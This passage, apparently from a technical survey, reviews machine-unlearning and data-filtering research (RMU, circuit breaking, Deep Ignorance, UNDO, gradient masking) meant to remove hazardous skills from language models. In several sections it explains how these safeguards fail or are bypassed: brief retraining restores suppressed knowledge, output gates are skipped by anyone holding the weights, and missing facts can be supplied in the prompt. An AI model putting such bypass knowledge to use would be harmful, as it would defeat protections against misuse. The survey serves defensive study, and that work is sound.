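Suppose a neuron's inputs average 3 on coding, with a standard deviation of 1, and 0 on mathematics, with a standard deviation of 2. An input of 4, one standard deviation above the coding average, fits coding much better, so with a probability of about 90% the method changes it to −2, one standard deviation below the mathematics average. The method flips the sign deliberately to further penalize the unwanted skill. It adjusts only the 0.5% to 3% of neurons whose two averages differ most.

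In tests on models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, adjusting more neurons caused more forgetting and had little effect on MMLU scores. But the method treats each neuron separately, so it can disturb activations that belong to neither skill. When Li, Sun and Weng used it to make an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model forget how to answer questions in German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic, the model also became significantly worse in at least one other language.

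Their second method, Key Space Detection, looks at all the neurons of a layer together. Their activations form the vector that ROME treats as the key in a lookup table. Li, Sun and Weng collect these vectors for questions that call on the unwanted skill and calculate the mean *μᵢ* and standard deviation *σᵢ* of each entry. They then draw a box around the vectors. A new vector *k* lies inside it if

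*μᵢ* − *ασᵢ* < *kᵢ* < *μᵢ* + *ασᵢ* for every entry *i*.

The constant *α* sets the size of the box. In the last layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, a box with *α* = 15 contained nearly all the vectors for mathematics questions. No vector for a coding question fell inside until *α* exceeded 20, so the two kinds of question are easy to tell apart. When a vector falls inside the box, the system stops the model and replaces its answer with "Your query is not valid."

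In an experiment that targeted coding and mathematics together in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, a gate placed in front of the model cut the MBPP score from 61.1% to 0.5% and the GSM8K score from 47.5% to 8.1%, while MMLU went from 64.9% to 64.8%. The model itself is unchanged, so it keeps both skills, and anyone who holds the weights can run it without the gate. The gate can also miss requests. Li, Sun and Weng drew its boxes from the benchmarks' training questions and tested them on other questions from the same benchmarks, so the scores do not show how the gate treats a coding task that is worded very differently.

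A company that doesn't release its model's weights may find a gate sufficient, since it adds almost no computation. For a chemistry assistant, the difficulty is drawing the box around the activations that should trigger the gate. Coding and school mathematics produce clearly separate clusters of activations, but requests for dangerous and harmless compounds might not. Li, Sun and Weng acknowledge that unlearning one skill while keeping another that depends heavily on it needs finer analysis than theirs.

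### Subtracting a skill from the weights

*Reveal and Release* (Xie, Teng and colleagues, 2025) changes the model's weights. The model first writes its own solutions to the problems in MBPP, and a search program looks for instructions that produce correct and varied answers. This gave 1,009 solutions, compared with the 374 reference solutions in the original dataset. The idea is that a model's own answers show how it represents the skill, whereas text from elsewhere may contain things the model never learned and omit things it did.

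The next step trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on these solutions. The adapter makes the model better at reproducing them, so subtracting it from the model's weights should make the model worse. Because this also damages other skills, a second adapter, trained on mathematics problems, is added to repair them. A full round is

*θ* ← *θ* + *λ*Δ_retain − *μ*Δ_forget,

where *θ* stands for the weights, Δ_retain and Δ_forget for the two adapters, and *λ* and *μ* for the sizes of the steps. The method trains the forget adapter after adding the retain adapter, so that it can catch any coding ability that the repair has brought back. For coding, Xie and colleagues used an initial subtraction and one such round.

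The table gives their results, in percent, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. MBPP+ uses 35 times as many test cases as MBPP. RMU is representation misdirection, which the next parts of this section explain.

| Method | MBPP | MBPP+ | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.3 | 56.6 | 74.4 |
| RMU | 20.6 | 15.9 | 74.6 |
| Subtraction, existing data | 1.9 | 1.3 | 65.2 |
| Iterative subtraction, self-generated data | 0.3 | 0.0 | 65.1 |

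Coding ability almost disappeared, but mathematics also fell by about nine points, even though the retain set consisted of mathematics problems. Skills outside the retain set had no such protection. The self-generated data made little difference here, since subtraction with existing data did nearly as well. It helped more when the target was toxic language or recognizing people's names. RMU preserved all of the mathematics but left almost a third of the original coding score.

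A score near zero on MBPP could mean that the model cannot program, or that it no longer answers this kind of question with working Python. MBPP+ cannot distinguish these cases, because its additional tests check the same kind of answer more strictly. A better test would ask for the same algorithms in other ways, such as describing them in English or correcting a faulty program. Under the earlier definition of a capability, removal requires the score to stay low even with the most effective prompt, and one benchmark contains only a small sample of possible prompts.

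Subtraction may also fail to remove a skill from the weights. Kodama and colleagues used the same operation in their two-layer networks, and the lost clause usually came back after training on other clauses. The edit had hardly changed the direction of the weights that encoded the clause. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means a right angle, the change was 0.004 in the neurons that detect clauses and 0.017 in those that suppress false alarms. Further training then moved the weights almost exactly back along the path of the edit, which random drift would not do. It is unknown whether this happens in large models, but a near-zero score on the skill does not rule it out.

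### What the WMDP benchmark measures

Researchers use coding as a stand-in for skills that would be dangerous to test openly. For the dangerous skills, most use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). It has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry, each with four options, so guessing scores 25%. Academics and consultants wrote the questions at a cost of over $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

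The benchmark measures dangerous knowledge only indirectly. A public test of that knowledge would spread it, so the questions cover material close to it, such as earlier steps, related topics or components. Li, Pan and colleagues checked whether this matters by privately testing two models on 122 biology questions they had removed as too sensitive to publish. Both models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, before and after unlearning.

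The other gap is between knowledge and capability. The private questions are also multiple choice, so they do not test whether a model can use what it knows. Choosing the right answer from four is easier than producing it, and much easier than carrying out a long task in which each step depends on the last. Li, Pan and colleagues accept that a model with a high score may not reason well enough to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps, but they add that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse. This is plausible for a model that never learned the material, but less so for one trained to do badly on the subject, since the training may have suppressed the knowledge without removing it. A planner can also get its facts from elsewhere, as Synthelite gets its reactions from a library.

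In *SoSBENCH*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) make a similar objection. They cite a typical WMDP question, about the concentration at which a toxic gas becomes dangerous, and class it as low-hazard fact retrieval. They built their own benchmark of 3,000 harmful requests in six scientific fields from substances and concepts that official regulations list as hazardous. Only 0.2% of the requests are for a fact, while 61.2% are for procedures or for writing that someone could misuse.

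### Representation misdirection

Li, Pan and colleagues also proposed a way to lower WMDP scores. It trains the model to have different activations when it reads hazardous text and the same activations as before when it reads anything else. The total loss is

*L* = *L*_forget + *αL*_retain,

where *α* sets the balance. The retain part is the average squared distance between the activations of the new model *M* and those of a frozen copy *M*₀ of the original, at one chosen layer:

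*L*_retain = E‖*M*(*x*) − *M*₀(*x*)‖², over texts *x* in the retain set.

The forget part has the same form but a different target. In the version called CUT, the target is the original activation plus a multiple of a "novice" direction. To find this direction, one gives the model a prompt that calls it a novice at, say, penetration testing, and another that calls it an expert, and subtracts the second activation vector from the first. Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, is the version that later researchers usually test. It dispenses with the novice and pushes the activations towards a random direction *u*:

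*L*_forget = E‖*M*(*x*) − *cu*‖², over texts *x* in the forget set,

where *c* sets how far they should go. The later layers then receive a vector that has nothing to do with the text. The loss looks at only one layer, and with CUT it was enough to train that layer and the two before it, which makes the method cheap even for large models.

CUT lowered the biology score of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 65.5% to 29.3% and its computer security score from 42.9% to 24.9%. Zephyr's MMLU score fell from 58.5% to 57.0%. In Yi, a 34-billion-parameter model, the biology score fell from 76.3% to 30.9% and the MMLU score from 72.9% to 69.0%. RMU has remained the standard for comparison. In November 2026, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* reported a method that gave two small models lower WMDP scores and slightly higher MMLU scores than RMU did.

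Zephyr's average MMLU score fell only slightly, and it kept its performance in college biology and college computer science, but it did much worse on virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the hazardous material. Medical students and network administrators need knowledge from these subjects. The retain set was general text from Wikipedia, which gave the method no way to distinguish ordinary virology from bioweapons knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues had collected retain sets of ordinary biology and computer science for this purpose, but the method worked better without them because text so close to the forget set tended to teach the model what it was supposed to lose. They suggest giving approved users, such as virologists, access to the original model.

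"The WMDP Benchmark", which introduced the leading unlearning method, RMU, left chemistry out of its unlearning experiments because it was unclear whether the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities. The safety team with the chemistry assistant is therefore asking for something that the paper deliberately did not test.

Li, Pan and colleagues also tested whether the unlearned model still had the knowledge. They trained linear probes at every layer on half of the WMDP questions, and the probes' accuracy on the other half was only slightly above chance. An automated search for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) also failed on the two questions they tried, and the unlearned model produced gibberish. They took both results as evidence that the method does more than hide the knowledge.

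The gibberish suggests that the model retains some knowledge of virology. Someone who has never studied the subject gives a wrong answer in normal sentences, but this model breaks down when the subject comes up, so it must still recognise it. Probes test whether an answer is readable from the activations, which RMU disrupts, so the weights can still hold an answer that the probes miss. Deeb and Roger found this when they retrained models on some of the forgotten facts and most of the others came back, after RMU as well as after the gradient methods. When no probe can read an attribute, it is gone for the purposes of a hiring tool, but the same result for a WMDP answer doesn't show whether the weights still hold it.

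RMU has much less effect on requests that go beyond multiple choice. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-5 judge how often a model's responses violated a safety policy. After RMU, the rate fell from 90.3% to 89.6% for Zephyr and from 80.6% to 77.5% for Mixtral, a larger model. Most of the improvement was in biology, where Mixtral's rate fell from 79.2% to 57.2%. In chemistry, which Jiang and colleagues list among the unlearned subjects, Zephyr's rate rose from 75.0% to 77.8% and Mixtral's fell from 67.0% to 65.8%. Both models lost about one point on MMLU.

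These rates don't directly measure capability either. The judge is instructed to count even a partly correct answer as a violation, so a model that has lost some of its knowledge but still tries to help can keep a high rate. The rates suggest that RMU did not make these two models much less willing to respond, but they don't measure how useful the responses would have been to someone with bad intentions.

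### Legitimate and harmful uses of the same knowledge

Recent work tries to protect legitimate science by showing the method where the boundary runs. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, uses pairs of requests from the same field, one harmful and one legitimate, such as exploiting a flaw in a program and checking that a repair works. The method runs the model on the legitimate requests and finds the directions *V* that account for 95% of the size of their activations, measured by squared length. It then trains the model against hazardous text, but filters every change Δ*W* to a weight matrix:

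*W*′ = *W* + Δ*W*(*I* − *VVᵀ*).

If an activation lies entirely within the protected directions, the bracket turns it into zero and the layer's output stays the same. Erasing an attribute uses a similar projection, but that one removes a direction from the activations, while this one keeps the weight change away from the protected directions. In the layers that Ronchetti edited, the protected directions took up only 8% of the available dimensions on average, leaving the rest for unlearning.

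The method separated harmful from legitimate requests well in one model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. Its compliance with harmful requests fell from 22.5% to 3.9%, and it still answered all of the legitimate ones, although the test measures only whether the model refuses, not whether its answers are good. But its WMDP score for computer security barely changed, from 49.3% to 48.0%.

Ronchetti's explanation is that the training makes technical continuations less likely, so a model that already tends to refuse will do that instead. SmolLM3 fits this explanation, since it hardly ever refused harmful requests before or after the training. Granite was the only model whose score on WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge, fell a lot, from 38.4% to 28.1%. However, its score on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, also fell, from 52.4% to 32.3%.

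Ronchetti also trained the unlearned Qwen model briefly on further hazardous text, and its WMDP score did not recover. This is weak evidence of durability because unlearning had lowered the score by only about one point. Ronchetti acknowledges this limit and the lack of a direct comparison with RMU, and concludes that the method mainly steers the model towards refusal and does not erase the underlying facts.

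### A thin layer over an intact skill

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and Lubana, 2023) offers an explanation for such results. It found that fine-tuning on artificial tasks rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities. Fine-tuning usually adds a "wrapper", a minimal transformation on top of an existing capability, which makes the capability itself seem to have changed. Very little further training on a task that uses the hidden capability brings it back.

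The finding is a problem for any method that relies on fine-tuning. Training rewards a change in the model's output, and the smallest change that achieves this often leaves the skill intact and interferes with its use. RMU is designed to do something similar, retraining three layers to scramble the activations. Such a change can also be undone without an attacker. Jain and colleagues warn that a company can accidentally remove a model's safety wrapper by fine-tuning the model for a task that seems unrelated.

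Pruning deletes neurons instead of training them, so it may do more than add a wrapper around the skill, as Pochinkov and Schoots hoped. But a skill that uses many neurons could survive in those that remain.

### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

If the old weights still contain the skill, one could discard them and keep only the behaviour. Distillation trains a student model to give the same next-word probabilities as a teacher model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) use an unlearned model as the teacher and a network with random weights as the student. The student can learn only what the teacher's outputs reveal, so a skill absent from them should not pass to it.

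Their first experiment shows that a model's behaviour is weak evidence that a skill has been removed. They trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, with Korean as the skill to be removed. They trained a second model on the English alone to represent the ideal result of unlearning, since it never learned Korean. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until their outputs were nearly identical. A network with random weights learned to imitate the English-only model equally well.

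Finally, they trained all three models on Korean. The formerly bilingual student learned it quickly, while the student that had started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the model that had never seen Korean. The two students had behaved alike before this test, so no test of outputs alone would have told them apart, and the difference has to come from what was left in the formerly bilingual student's weights. The same happened with arithmetic, where the goal was to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

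In practice a developer has no ideal model to imitate, so Lee and colleagues made the teacher with ordinary unlearning methods. They tried gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model towards complete uncertainty on the unwanted material, and distillation slowed relearning with all three. The quality of the teacher still matters. On arithmetic, the model unlearned with RMU scored 62% on the problems it should have kept and 6.8% on those it should have lost, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the uncertainty method. The student distilled from the RMU model was also less resistant to relearning.

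Training a student from scratch is expensive. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues damage the unlearned model instead of discarding it, and then repair it by distillation. They call this UNDO. The damaged weights are

*θ*_damaged = (1 − *α*)*θ*_unlearned + *αβN*,

where *N* is random noise and *β* sets its scale. With *α* = 0 the model is undamaged, and with *α* = *β* = 1 nothing of it remains. More damage makes the skill harder to relearn but takes longer to repair. At the strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining from scratch with perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires someone to label all of it.

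Kodama and colleagues found a similar contrast in their two-layer networks. A distilled student encoded the remaining clauses almost at right angles to the original encoding. Training on the other clauses, or on all the clauses together, did not restore the lost clause within the period they allowed. Only training on the lost clause alone restored it, which amounts to teaching it again.

The evidence that UNDO works on hazardous knowledge is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied it to the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model after unlearning the WMDP subjects. Relearning became slower in both biology and computer security, but MMLU scores were 4.88% lower on average, and some other methods balanced robustness and general knowledge about as well. Lee and colleagues suspect that the repair was too short, because they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the original training used. A company with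 the full data and more computing power could test this.

Korean and multiplication are also convenient targets, because a teacher can stop showing them without losing much else. A chemistry assistant must still plan harmless syntheses, and its student would learn planning from those answers. Distillation can drop skills that don't appear in the teacher's outputs, but it copies everything the teacher still does, including choosing bonds and finding materials, which a dangerous synthesis would also require.

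## Withholding the knowledge a capability draws on

A skill is of little use in a field the model knows nothing about. A good planner who has never studied virology cannot plan a virology experiment. A developer who cannot remove planning itself might therefore make sure the model never learns the facts a dangerous plan would need.

Suppose a task has five independent steps that must all succeed. A model that knows the field gets each step right with probability 0.95, so it completes the task 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the time. A model that lacks the knowledge gets each step right with probability 0.6, so it completes the task only 0.6⁵ ≈ 8% of the time. If a user looks up all five steps and puts them in the prompt, the second model also gets each step right with probability 0.95, and its success rate rises to 77%. If the user can find only three, its success rate is 0.95³ × 0.6² ≈ 31%.

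The calculation assumes the model gets one attempt at each step. If it could detect failures and try each step up to three times, with independent attempts, the chance of success at each step would rise from 0.6 to 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 0.94, and the whole task would succeed about 72% of the time. Withholding knowledge therefore protects best where failed steps are hard to detect or retry.

### Filtering the training data

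In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after removing documents related to biological threats from the training data. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The last 50 billion were used in a separate stage, called annealing, which had a larger share of instructional and specialist text.

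The filters use a blocklist of technical terms that a separate language model extracted from the hazardous papers collected for the WMDP benchmark. The strong filter discards every document that contains at least two of these terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in annealing. The weak filter does the same in the main stage, but in annealing it passes the flagged documents to a small classifier and discards only those the classifier also labels hazardous, which reduced the share removed to 4.96%. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

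A model that always picks the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so O'Brien and colleagues used two harder versions. The first leaves out questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. The second compares the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, without ever showing the options together. Guessing scores about 25% on both. The general average in the table covers MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading, and all figures are percentages.

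| Model | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, answers scored separately | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

Both filtered models score close to chance on the second biology test but well above chance on the first, perhaps because some options can be ruled out without knowledge of the subject. Filtering barely reduced general knowledge. However, the filter suits this benchmark unusually well, since the papers used to build the blocklist include sources for the questions. The unfiltered model also had less than expert knowledge, as O'Brien and colleagues trained it only until it scored 50% on the original biology questions.

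Next, they tried to teach the models the missing material by training them for another 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens from the same hazardous papers. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after training. Those safeguards used circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, disrupts the model's activations on hazardous text. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles alone quickly undid circuit breaking, but it had no effect on the filtered models' biology scores. This is what one would expect if circuit breaking suppresses knowledge that the weights still hold, while the filtered models lack that knowledge and have to be taught it.

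Someone can still teach these models the withheld knowledge. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 training steps is not much in absolute terms. They expect the bigger obstacle to be collecting good text on a dangerous subject, which may cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts.

They also added false biology to the training data, on the theory that a model trained on errors would be harder to teach than one that lacked the knowledge. The method failed, and training on the false texts often raised the filtered models' scores, possibly because exposure to biological language helped them guess better.

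A filter that discards whole documents also removes the harmless sentences in them. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as the related subject to keep. A classifier marks each token as medical or not. The stricter version replaces each medical token with a placeholder, which the model is never trained to predict.

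They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as a filtered one. At the largest size, it would need one 7,000th of the computation to match token filtering and about one 30th to match document filtering. These differences are so large partly because loss falls slowly as computation grows, so a moderate difference in loss corresponds to a very large difference in computation. But the effect also grew with model size, and other test results are consistent with this. The largest token-filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one filtered model wrote that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria". The largest token-filtered models did slightly worse than the unfiltered model on biology and no worse on other subjects.

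Rathi and Radford also compared token filtering with RMU. At 1.8 billion parameters, restoring the model's medical ability to normal took 13 times as many tokens after the stricter token filtering as after RMU.

### Behaviour that needs no special knowledge

Filtering has worked less well against toxic language. Two earlier studies found that models trained without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered models, after both had received safety training. Their explanation was that a model may have to know what harmful text looks like to avoid it.

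O'Brien and colleagues speculate that this explanation applies to propensities, such as toxicity or a willingness to go along with harmful requests. They reason that a model needs no precise information to be insulting, so removing a small set of documents would not prevent it, whereas scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training data, which a filter can find. When they tested a filtered model from one of the earlier studies, it did not consistently resist further training better than unfiltered models did.

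The division into knowledge and propensities leaves out general skills, but the same reasoning suggests that a filter would fail to remove them too. Ruis and colleagues' findings on mathematics suggest that a chemistry model would learn from thousands of harmless syntheses how to choose bonds when planning a new one. If so, a filter could keep the model from learning about particular dangerous compounds, but it could not remove the planning skill without also removing most of organic chemistry from the training data.

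The worry that an ignorant model cannot learn to refuse seems less serious for knowledge than for toxicity. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. After the stricter token filtering, the model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think that a token-filtered model can recognise a medical question by its unfamiliar words. This would also explain why such models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, since both were unfamiliar. A developer would therefore find it hard to train such a model to refuse questions about one and answer questions about the other.

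### Confining the knowledge to removable weights

Filters depend on labels, and any dangerous text that a filter misses goes into training. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, propose selective gradient masking, a method that tolerates such mistakes. It lets the dangerous text into training but directs what the model learns from it into a small set of weights, which the developer deletes after training.

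Before training, the developer divides the weights into a small part *θ*_forget and a large part *θ*_retain. When the model trains on text labelled as dangerous, it uses all its weights to make predictions, but the update changes only the small part:

*θ*_forget ← *θ*_forget − *η*∇*L*, while *θ*_retain stays the same.

When text is labelled safe, the model runs with *θ*_forget set to zero, so the large part learns to work without it. Text without a confident label updates all the weights as usual. After training, the developer sets *θ*_forget to zero permanently.

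The method tolerates missing labels because of an effect called absorption. Once labelled examples have made the small part good at biology, for example, an unlabelled biology text also tends to change mainly that part. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this by switching off the masking and measuring how much different texts would change each set of weights.

In their first experiment, they trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with the aim of removing the Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the remaining weights. By the same measure, all the Spanish text that a filter misses counts as leaked. Leakage fell as the models grew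 from 8 to 64 million parameters.

In a second, more realistic experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units for biology. They compared selective masking with a weak filter that removed only biology articles and a strict one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of performance on other subjects, selective masking removed more biology knowledge than either filter.

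Shilov and colleagues then retrained the models on biology until the models predicted it as well as an unfiltered model. This took 13 million biology tokens after RMU, 85 million after the weak filter, and 92 million after either the strict filter or selective masking. But masking made the model slightly worse at everything, equivalent to losing about 5% of its training computation, and this general weakness alone may slow relearning. When they compared the masked model with a weakly filtered model that was equally good at other subjects, the two relearned at the same rate in the later stages.

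Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, took the approach to models with up to 5 billion parameters. Their method, GRAM, adds a few small modules next to the feed-forward network in each layer, one for each sensitive subject. The output of the layer is

*h*_out = Σ *mᵢEᵢ*(*h*_in),

where *E*₁ is the main network, the other *Eᵢ* are the modules, and each *mᵢ* is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off. The main network is always on. During training, a virology text switches on the virology module and always changes it, but changes the shared weights only some of the time.

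In their main experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM kept or removed knowledge of these subjects about as well as filtering did. The four modules give 16 possible combinations from one training run, whereas filtering would need a separate run for each. A company could, for example, leave the virology module off for the public and turn it on for approved virologists.

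GRAM's clearest advantage appeared when half the training data had no labels. Roland and colleagues measure how much a model knows about a subject by finding the point in an ordinary model's training at which it reached the same loss. An earlier point means the model knows less, which is the aim here. On subjects that should have been missing, the filtered models matched an ordinary model 85% of the way through training, and GRAM with the modules off matched one at 60%. Even 60% is far from zero, but much of what helps a model predict a virology paper is general English and general science, which it learns from other texts.

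This may also explain how their results changed with model size. As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, filtered ones fell further behind ordinary ones on the missing subjects, and GRAM followed the same trend. Roland and colleagues suspect that small models mostly learn general features of language from any text, while larger models also learn what is specific to a subject. The evidence at 2 and 5 billion parameters is thin because each size had only one training run. Their relearning test was also mild, using about half a million tokens per subject, compared with the 300 million that O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues also warn that it may be impossible for any method to separate capabilities that overlap too much.

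### Supplying the missing information

A user can still put the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of hazardous biology papers. The model sees only the question in the closed-book version and also sees the abstract in the open-book version. The filtered models did well on the open-book version, but models with circuit breaking did not, because circuit breaking disrupts their processing of text about hazardous biology wherever it comes from. The two safeguards therefore complement each other, but no model withstood further training combined with having the abstract in the prompt.

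These questions were deliberately easy to answer with the abstract at hand, so they show that a filtered model can read about the subject, but not that it can carry out a long task in it. A user who wants help with such a task also has to know which information the model lacks. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if the information is easy to find with a search tool, the user could have found it without the model.

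*Deep Ignorance* gives experimental support to an argument that Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, had made in theory. Let *M* be a model that knows some forbidden material and *M̂* the same model after unlearning. They argue that a user can find a prompt *c* such that, for questions *x* about the forbidden material,

*M̂*(*c* + *x*) ≈ *M*(*x*).

They call this "ununlearning". It can happen even when unlearning is exact, meaning that *M̂* is a model that never trained on the material. Capable language models can generally learn from their prompts, so if the prompt contains what *M̂* lacks, *M̂* can use it. A better unlearning method could not prevent this.

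The user may not even have to supply much. In an example from Shumailov and colleagues, a cat has ears, eyes and a tail; a tiger is a big, striped cat; and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. If a developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, the model still has the concepts of cats, size and stripes. A user can then describe a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again without the word "tiger". Removing size and stripes as well would damage the model's concept of a zebra.

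Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers have to keep checking prompts and answers for forbidden material, though they expect this to be imperfect too, because the same request can be harmless in one context and dangerous in another. Their paper contains no experiments, and the tiger is an easy case because a few familiar words define it. A long laboratory procedure takes more explaining, and a model may misunderstand parts of it. So the argument shows that unlearning cannot guarantee safety, but not how much extra work it would create for a malicious user. In the five-step example, a user succeeds 31% of the time after finding information for three steps and 77% of the time after finding it for all five.

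### Recombining what the model has kept

A model can also derive forbidden knowledge by combining things it was supposed to keep. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of school chemistry, from which one can derive the formulas of toxic molecules. No single lesson is dangerous, and removing the whole curriculum would go too far. Barez and colleagues likewise count such dual-use knowledge among the main limits of unlearning as a safety measure.

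The problem of the Weasley siblings recurs here on a larger scale. The general rules of chemistry imply a toxic molecule's formula, but they also support countless harmless conclusions, so the least damaging option might be to leave the formula in place.

How far recombination undermines filtering depends on the subject. One question in WMDP is about which mutations researchers saw in a strain of bird flu that spread through the air between mammals. The answer is an experimental result that a model couldn't work out from general biology, which may be why the filtered models scored near chance. But a planner derives a synthesis route from reactions that chemists use every day, so a filter should protect less against dangerous syntheses than against dangerous virology. Nobody has compared the two directly. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also weak reasoners by current standards, and a stronger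 model could derive more from the same data.

Whether someone can complete a dangerous task also depends on what they already know. Bogen and colleagues describe someone who has a recipe for a toxic molecule but doesn't understand all of it. A model could help by explaining the difficult parts or describing one ordinary reaction the user was missing. Each answer would be harmless by itself, and many chemistry students would ask for the same thing. Removing information from the model doesn't let the developer control what users combine its remaining answers with.

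Recombination is easy to confuse with a failure of filtering. Bogen and colleagues mention CommonCanvas, an image generator whose developers trained it only on images with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw Mickey Mouse because the training images included people's own photographs of him, for instance from visits to Disney World, so the model did not need to construct him from images of other mice. A better filter would have caught those photographs, but a filter on dangerous documents would not remove the ordinary chemistry that a model could recombine.

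### When the model should use a supplied fact

Developers sometimes want a model to be able to use information from its prompt. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (Peng, Afshar and colleagues, 2026) studies "benign but protected" content, such as a chapter from a copyrighted book or a person's own records. The law may require a company to remove such content from the model, but a user who owns the book can still paste in a chapter and ask for a summary.

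Researchers tested whether unlearned models can still use a forgotten fact when the prompt supplies it. They taught the models facts about invented authors and then made them forget those facts. All six unlearning methods they tried on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model damaged this ability to some extent. In one test, the question was where the author Hina Ameen grew up, and the prompt included a passage saying that it was Karachi. The Gemma model answered Tokyo after unlearning with NPO and produced a string of meaningless syllables after RMU.

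Neither the forget part nor the retain part of the usual loss says what the model should do when a forgotten fact appears in the prompt, so the penalty on the fact can spread to that case. Peng and colleagues add a third part. For each question *q* about a forgotten fact, they put a passage *c* containing the answer in the prompt and compare the new model's probabilities, *p*_new, with those of the original model, *p*_orig:

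*L*_context = average of KL(*p*_new(· | *q*, *c*) ‖ *p*_orig(· | *q*, *c*)).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. The new part therefore trains the model to behave as it did before unlearning whenever its context contains the fact.

The table shows the results for three methods. UNDIAL trains the model towards altered answers instead of penalising the original ones. A language model judged the answers and scored them from 0 to 1. In each cell, the first number is the score without the third part and the second is the score with it. Ideally, the score is low when the prompt contains no passage and high when it does.

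| Model and method | Without the passage | With the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, NPO | 0.19 / 0.25 | 0.81 / 0.98 |
| Gemma, RMU | 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.00 / 0.99 |
| Gemma, UNDIAL | 0.39 / 0.38 | 0.82 / 0.98 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.14 / 0.20 | 0.84 / 0.95 |
| Qwen, RMU | 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.05 / 0.97 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.38 / 0.39 | 0.97 / 0.98 |

With RMU, the model went from being unable to answer questions from a passage about a forgotten author to answering them almost perfectly, and it still couldn't answer from memory. With NPO, the models also recalled slightly more without the passage, which is a small drawback. Scores with the passage fell when it was buried in longer text or mixed with contradictory statements, but the third part still helped a good deal.

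Circuit breaking leaves a model unable to use a virology abstract in its prompt, much as ordinary RMU leaves it unable to use a passage about Hina Ameen. O'Brien and colleagues count this inability as a success, while Peng and colleagues count it as damage. Both are right, because the first group wants to remove a capability and the second wants to remove facts. If the woman who asked for the removal of her birthday later pastes in a form containing it and asks how old she will be next June, the model should answer. The developer promised to remove the stored date, and using the one on the form does not put it back into the weights. But if someone pastes a set of reactions into the chemistry assistant and it combines them into a route to a dangerous compound, the safety team has failed, however thoroughly it removed those reactions from the weights.

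For a stored fact, this holds only when the user supplies the fact itself. Bogen and colleagues consider a model that has lost all its training data about one person but has learned about many similar people. A user who types in the person's address and other public details might get a correct guess about that person's health. That guess would reveal private information the user did not have, even though the model used none of the removed data.

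O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps its model's weights private could train the model without dual-use knowledge and let trusted users connect it to a database that contains this knowledge. For this to work, the filtered model must be good at using what it reads, so the approach protects against other users only as long as they cannot find the same material elsewhere.

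## Targets that do not fit the three kinds

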